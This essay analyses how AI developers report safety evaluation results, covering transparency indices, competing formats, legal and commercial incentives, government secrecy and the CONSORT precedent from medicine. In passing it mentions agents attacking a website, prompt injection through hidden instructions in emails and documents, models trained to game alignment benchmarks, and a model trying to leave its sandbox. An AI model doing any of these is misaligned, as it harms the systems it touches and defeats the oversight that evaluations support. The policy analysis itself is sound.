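Safety teams often write their model reports just before a release, when they have the least time. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that testing periods had shrunk from weeks to days. It adds that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and published one later. This evidence is second-hand and dates from 2025, but it fits with the four days that SecureBio had to test GPT-6 Astra.

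The number of models adds to the work of reporting. SemiAnalysis' total comes to about 95 releases per company, and few companies could write a full report on each. A sensible format would include a full report on the flagship model and a line or two on each variant, stating how it differs from the flagship and whether anyone tested it separately. Readers would then at least know when a safety result did not apply to the version they were using.

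Some of the richest companies disclose little, which cost does not explain. AI21 Labs and Writer scored well above Google, OpenAI and Meta on the Transparency Index, though they are far smaller. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Comparing small and large companies this way is imperfect, because small companies may have fewer dangerous capabilities to report on and the index covers many subjects besides safety. Still, Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mainly reflect how much a company prioritises transparency.

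Developers seem to have become less willing to report on their own practices. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports to Stanford CRFM's transparency index. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) states that only seven did so in 2025, and that researchers had to compile reports for the other six companies assessed, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Writing a report may have helped, but companies with more to disclose were probably also more willing to write one.

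Developers could add much of the information missing from safety results with almost no effort. Testing software already records settings such as the maximum length of an answer, and the person who ran the test knows whether the safeguards were on. A human baseline or a second round of elicitation, however, can take weeks and a lot of money. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason for a company to leave out the settings of tests it did run, even if it is a fair reason for limited testing.

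### Dangerous and secret details

Publishing some test details, such as the prompts that defeated a safeguard, would help attackers, and companies also have legitimate secrets, such as how they train a model to refuse. Neither reason applies to basic settings such as the number of attempts. In place of dangerous details, STREAM allows a developer to publish a statement from a trusted outsider. But outsiders must be able to speak freely for this to work, and none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's rating promised to let them.

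METR's report on how OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much an outside investigator can publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. She attributes such gaps to limited staff time and the need to redact intellectual property. Cotra, who worked on the report, thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. She is not a neutral judge of her own work, but the report suggests that investigators can protect a company's secrets and still publish more than a verdict.

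### Commercial and legal reasons to say little

Even a company with nothing to hide can lose sales by being the first to adopt a stricter format. Suppose a developer starts giving attackers ten attempts instead of one, and its published refusal rate drops from 98% to 90%. A competitor with an equally safe model keeps publishing its single-attempt score of 98%. Customers who read only the headline figures will prefer the competitor.

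If both companies had to use the same number of attempts, neither would be at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for adopting a format jointly or by law. It also explains why companies can sincerely support a common standard while none adopts it alone.

Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern. The five Frontier Model Forum members in their index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to fix many of the gaps they found.

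Developers can also leave out tests that might make them look bad. CAISI, NIST's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, and noted that its developer, Z.ai, had reported no results on agent security. CAISI ran its own test of whether attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and type of attack, it used the most effective of 31 public methods.

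Z.ai may never have run such a test, and the Future of Life Institute considers the company more transparent than its Chinese peers. But a customer who wants to let the model read company email needs this result. A format with a required entry for untested risks, like the one in the AI RMF's Measure 1.1, would at least show the customer that the result was missing.

Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because California can fine a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise creates a new way to break the law. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the twelve frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. xAI made these changes a month before the governor signed SB 53,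 so the law's penalties were at most one of its reasons.

Competition also makes it hard for companies to agree on a format in private. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information with competitors is very difficult socially and legally, and that a private programme for sharing evidence has proved very difficult. As a result, company researchers learn about each other's methods mainly from published papers and model reports. These are often too vague to help, so each company has a selfish reason to want better reports from the others.

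### Scores that become targets

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If every developer had to publish its score on the same refusal test, each would have a strong reason to train its models on similar requests. Scores would rise whether or not the models became safer in real use. Cotra thinks something like this may already have happened with alignment benchmarks. Companies report good results on them, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has made the models better behaved or only better at the benchmarks.

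The objection is much stronger against common tests than against a common format for describing them. Stating that it made ten attempts or left the safeguards on does not raise a developer's score. A good format would also make it easier to detect that a developer had trained its model on the test, because the developer would have to disclose the overlap between its training data and the test questions. No company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed this overlap.

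Companies can also game a format by filling every field with vague answers. Wan and colleagues made their indicators stricter partly because earlier editions had given points for disclosures that nobody could use. A company could similarly fill a field about methods with "Standard safety evaluation performed". Whoever maintains a format therefore has to define what counts as an answer and periodically check some of the answers.

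### Competing formats

A developer that wanted to follow a standard in late 2026 would have many to choose from. It could check its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, fill in NIST's draft template, answer the Hiroshima questions and convert its scores into Every Eval Ever records, on top of what California and the EU require. Each takes time, and a company could reasonably wait to see which standard its customers and regulators prefer.

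Waiting is less risky than it seems, because the formats overlap heavily. A company that recorded the model version, settings, number of questions and uncertainty for every test could reuse most of this information in any format. But converters can't recover a setting that nobody recorded, and the June audit for Evaluation Cards found that almost every result was missing at least one basic setting.

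The formats differ in which facts they treat as important. STREAM and the international network's guidance for outside testers both call for reporting whether the safeguards were on, while Every Eval Ever has no standard field for it. A company could therefore complete one format perfectly and still omit the information that readers of another most need. The formats' maintainers could help a lot by agreeing on a short list of facts that every format requires. This would be much easier than merging the formats, and developers could start collecting those facts before anyone had settled which format would win.

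### Methods that change faster than standards

The science of AI safety testing is young, and people who work on it disagree about basic questions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) described "industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk". A standard that required today's methods could become outdated as quickly as a law that named specific benchmarks, and running outdated tests would leave staff less time to develop good ones.

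Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched its best-performing peer on every criterion. This imaginary company would score 75% on risk governance, such as internal audits and board oversight, while the median company scored 20%. On analysing and evaluating risks, it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. The researchers suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because most companies don't use the good practices that exist, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because nobody has developed good enough practices yet.

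Developers could move towards a common format for results mostly by copying each other, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, as with the model reports of spring 2025. On the transparency of evaluation results, at least one company has promised nearly everything SaferAI looked for except independent outside reports, while others have promised nothing.

The Transparency Index shows how frequent revision makes scores harder to compare over time. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed 91 of its 100 indicators, which kept the index up to date with developments such as AI agents and made it more demanding. But readers now struggle to tell how much of the 18-point fall since 2024 comes from changes in what companies disclose and how much from the new indicators. Keeping the old indicators would have made the trend clear, but part of it would have concerned disclosures that no longer matter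 much. A reporting format could reduce this problem by keeping a small set of basic facts fixed and revising the rest.

#### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Cotra, writing about the danger that humanity loses control of AI systems, doubts that the industry is ready for audits and verification. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She also argues that companies' claims about this danger are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. An auditor would therefore have very little to check.

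Under one proposal, companies and outside investigators would produce much more evidence before anyone tries to certify it. Like scientists, investigators would form a hypothesis about a risk, look for different ways to test it, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. A company's competitors could then try the same safety methods on their own models. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

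An auditor cannot check the claim "Our model is unlikely to escape human control", because it specifies no test to repeat and no result that would prove it wrong. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can check a claim such as "Our model tried to leave its sandbox in 3 of 1,000 attempts, with safeguards off". Even if this second claim is true, it may be weak evidence about the first, because nobody knows how well behaviour in such a test predicts behaviour in a much more powerful system.

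Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control but weaker for some other subjects. Developers already make fairly precise claims about refusal rates and laboratory troubleshooting, and others could check these if the evaluation settings were public. She also has a stake, since organisations like METR would carry out many of the investigations she recommends, though she stresses that her views are her own.

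The opposing worry is that a standard adopted now would lock in immature methods, just as a detailed government test for safe aircraft written in 1920 might have kept engineers working on wooden biplanes for years. A columnist at Semafor comes close to this view when he compares AI safety today with aviation in the 1920s. Flying became safe only after decades of research, regulation and lessons from accidents. He sees little prospect of certifying a language model as safe, since nobody fully understands how these models work.

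The comparison with aviation supports caution about setting fixed tests and limits, but it is a poor argument against recording what happened in each test. The aviation industry could not have learned from its accidents if every airline had described them in its own way or kept them secret. The columnist himself points out that the comparison also fails if an AI system permanently escapes human control, because people would have no chance to learn from that accident.

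Cotra and the columnist agree that the methods are immature. Cotra sees this as a reason to publish more, since immature methods improve through a shared body of evidence. She eventually wants common technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally. A format in which companies reported their evidence and settings but remained free to change their tests would be compatible with her view, and would mostly avoid freezing current methods in place.

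### Governments that keep their criteria private

Governments could speed up adoption of a common format by publishing the one they use. The US government has mostly not done this. In June 2026, it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the general public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but criticised the lack of "any defined standards or benchmarks for what does make a model safe to release".

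By August, the White House had discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework's details, and without them the public can't judge whether the tests are any good. Semafor reports that the main criticism is that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret.

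The Semafor columnist replies that there "isn't a ball to hide yet", because the government knows less about AI safety than the companies do. He thinks the framework is really meant to warn officials early about what new models can do. That information could be valuable for both attacking and defending computer networks, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

This is a good reason to keep some results secret, and perhaps the exact tasks, but not the general criteria, such as which risks officials examine, how many attempts they allow and whether they test with the safeguards off. If the criteria are as crude as the columnist suggests, publishing them would do little harm, and outside experts could help improve them.

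Government secrecy also affects what developers publish. A company that needs the government's approval will assign its best people to answer the government's questions. If those questions were public, the answers could form the core of a common report, with the dangerous details removed. While they remain secret, only the government sees the most important part of the company's work, and the company writes a different document for everyone else. Smaller and foreign developers may not learn what the questions were.

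China has a similar problem with test results. In July 2025, CAICT, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute's tests have found serious risks but that most of the published results are anonymous. Customers therefore know that some Chinese models did badly but usually can't find out which.

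Chinese developers also have little official reason to publish results themselves. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that China's leading AI companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If that is right, a publication requirement could change their behaviour quickly, while a voluntary format would probably have little effect.

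### What a reporting checklist changed in medicine

Medical researchers had the same problem with clinical trials. Reports often left out facts readers needed, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. In 1996, a group of experts published CONSORT, a checklist for reports on randomised trials, with a diagram that shows how many patients entered the trial, how many dropped out and how many remained in the analysis. The group revised it in 2001 and 2010, and many medical journals now endorse it.

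CONSORT is a format standard, like STREAM, so a report on a badly designed trial can still satisfy it.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarise a systematic review of whether trial reports became more complete when a journal endorsed the CONSORT checklist. The review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not, and reports in the same journal before and after endorsement. EQUATOR Network's *Systematic Review evaluating the impact of CONSORT just published* gives the main result, which is that reports published under endorsement were significantly more complete on several key items in both comparisons.

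This is encouraging, but neither comparison proves that CONSORT caused the improvement. Journals that endorsed it may already have had stricter editors. Comparing a journal with its own past avoids that problem, but trial reporting may have been improving everywhere. The two comparisons have different weaknesses and both found better reporting with endorsement, so endorsement probably did help.

Journals can endorse a checklist without refusing papers that ignore it, and endorsement did not help enough to make trial reports complete. Of 469 trials that researchers checked for 2009, 13 years after the first version of the checklist, only 263 (56%) included the recommended diagram. A missing diagram is one of the easiest faults for an editor to spot.

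If AI developers follow the same path as medical researchers, a widely endorsed checklist would make reports somewhat better within a few years but leave many gaps. To close those gaps, someone would have to send incomplete reports back. Medical journal editors can do this, and researchers accept it because they need publications for their careers. An AI company publishes its model report on its own website without needing anyone's permission. The closest equivalents to editors are regulators and large customers, who could refuse reports that omit the basic evaluation settings.

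The parallel with medicine also fails in other ways. A randomised trial has a fairly stable design, so a checklist from 2010 still covers most of what readers need today. AI testers have moved from asking single questions to running agents for hours, and nobody writing a checklist in 2023 would have had reason to include the harness. A drug doesn't change after its trial, whereas a developer can retrain a model or alter its filters a week after testing it. Trial reports also seldom contain anything that would help an attacker, so medical editors rarely have to decide which details to withhold.

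AI developers can recover missing details more easily than doctors who run clinical trials. A developer that forgot to record the number of attempts can usually check its logs or run the test again, while a doctor who forgot to record how patients were assigned to treatments can't repeat the trial to find out.
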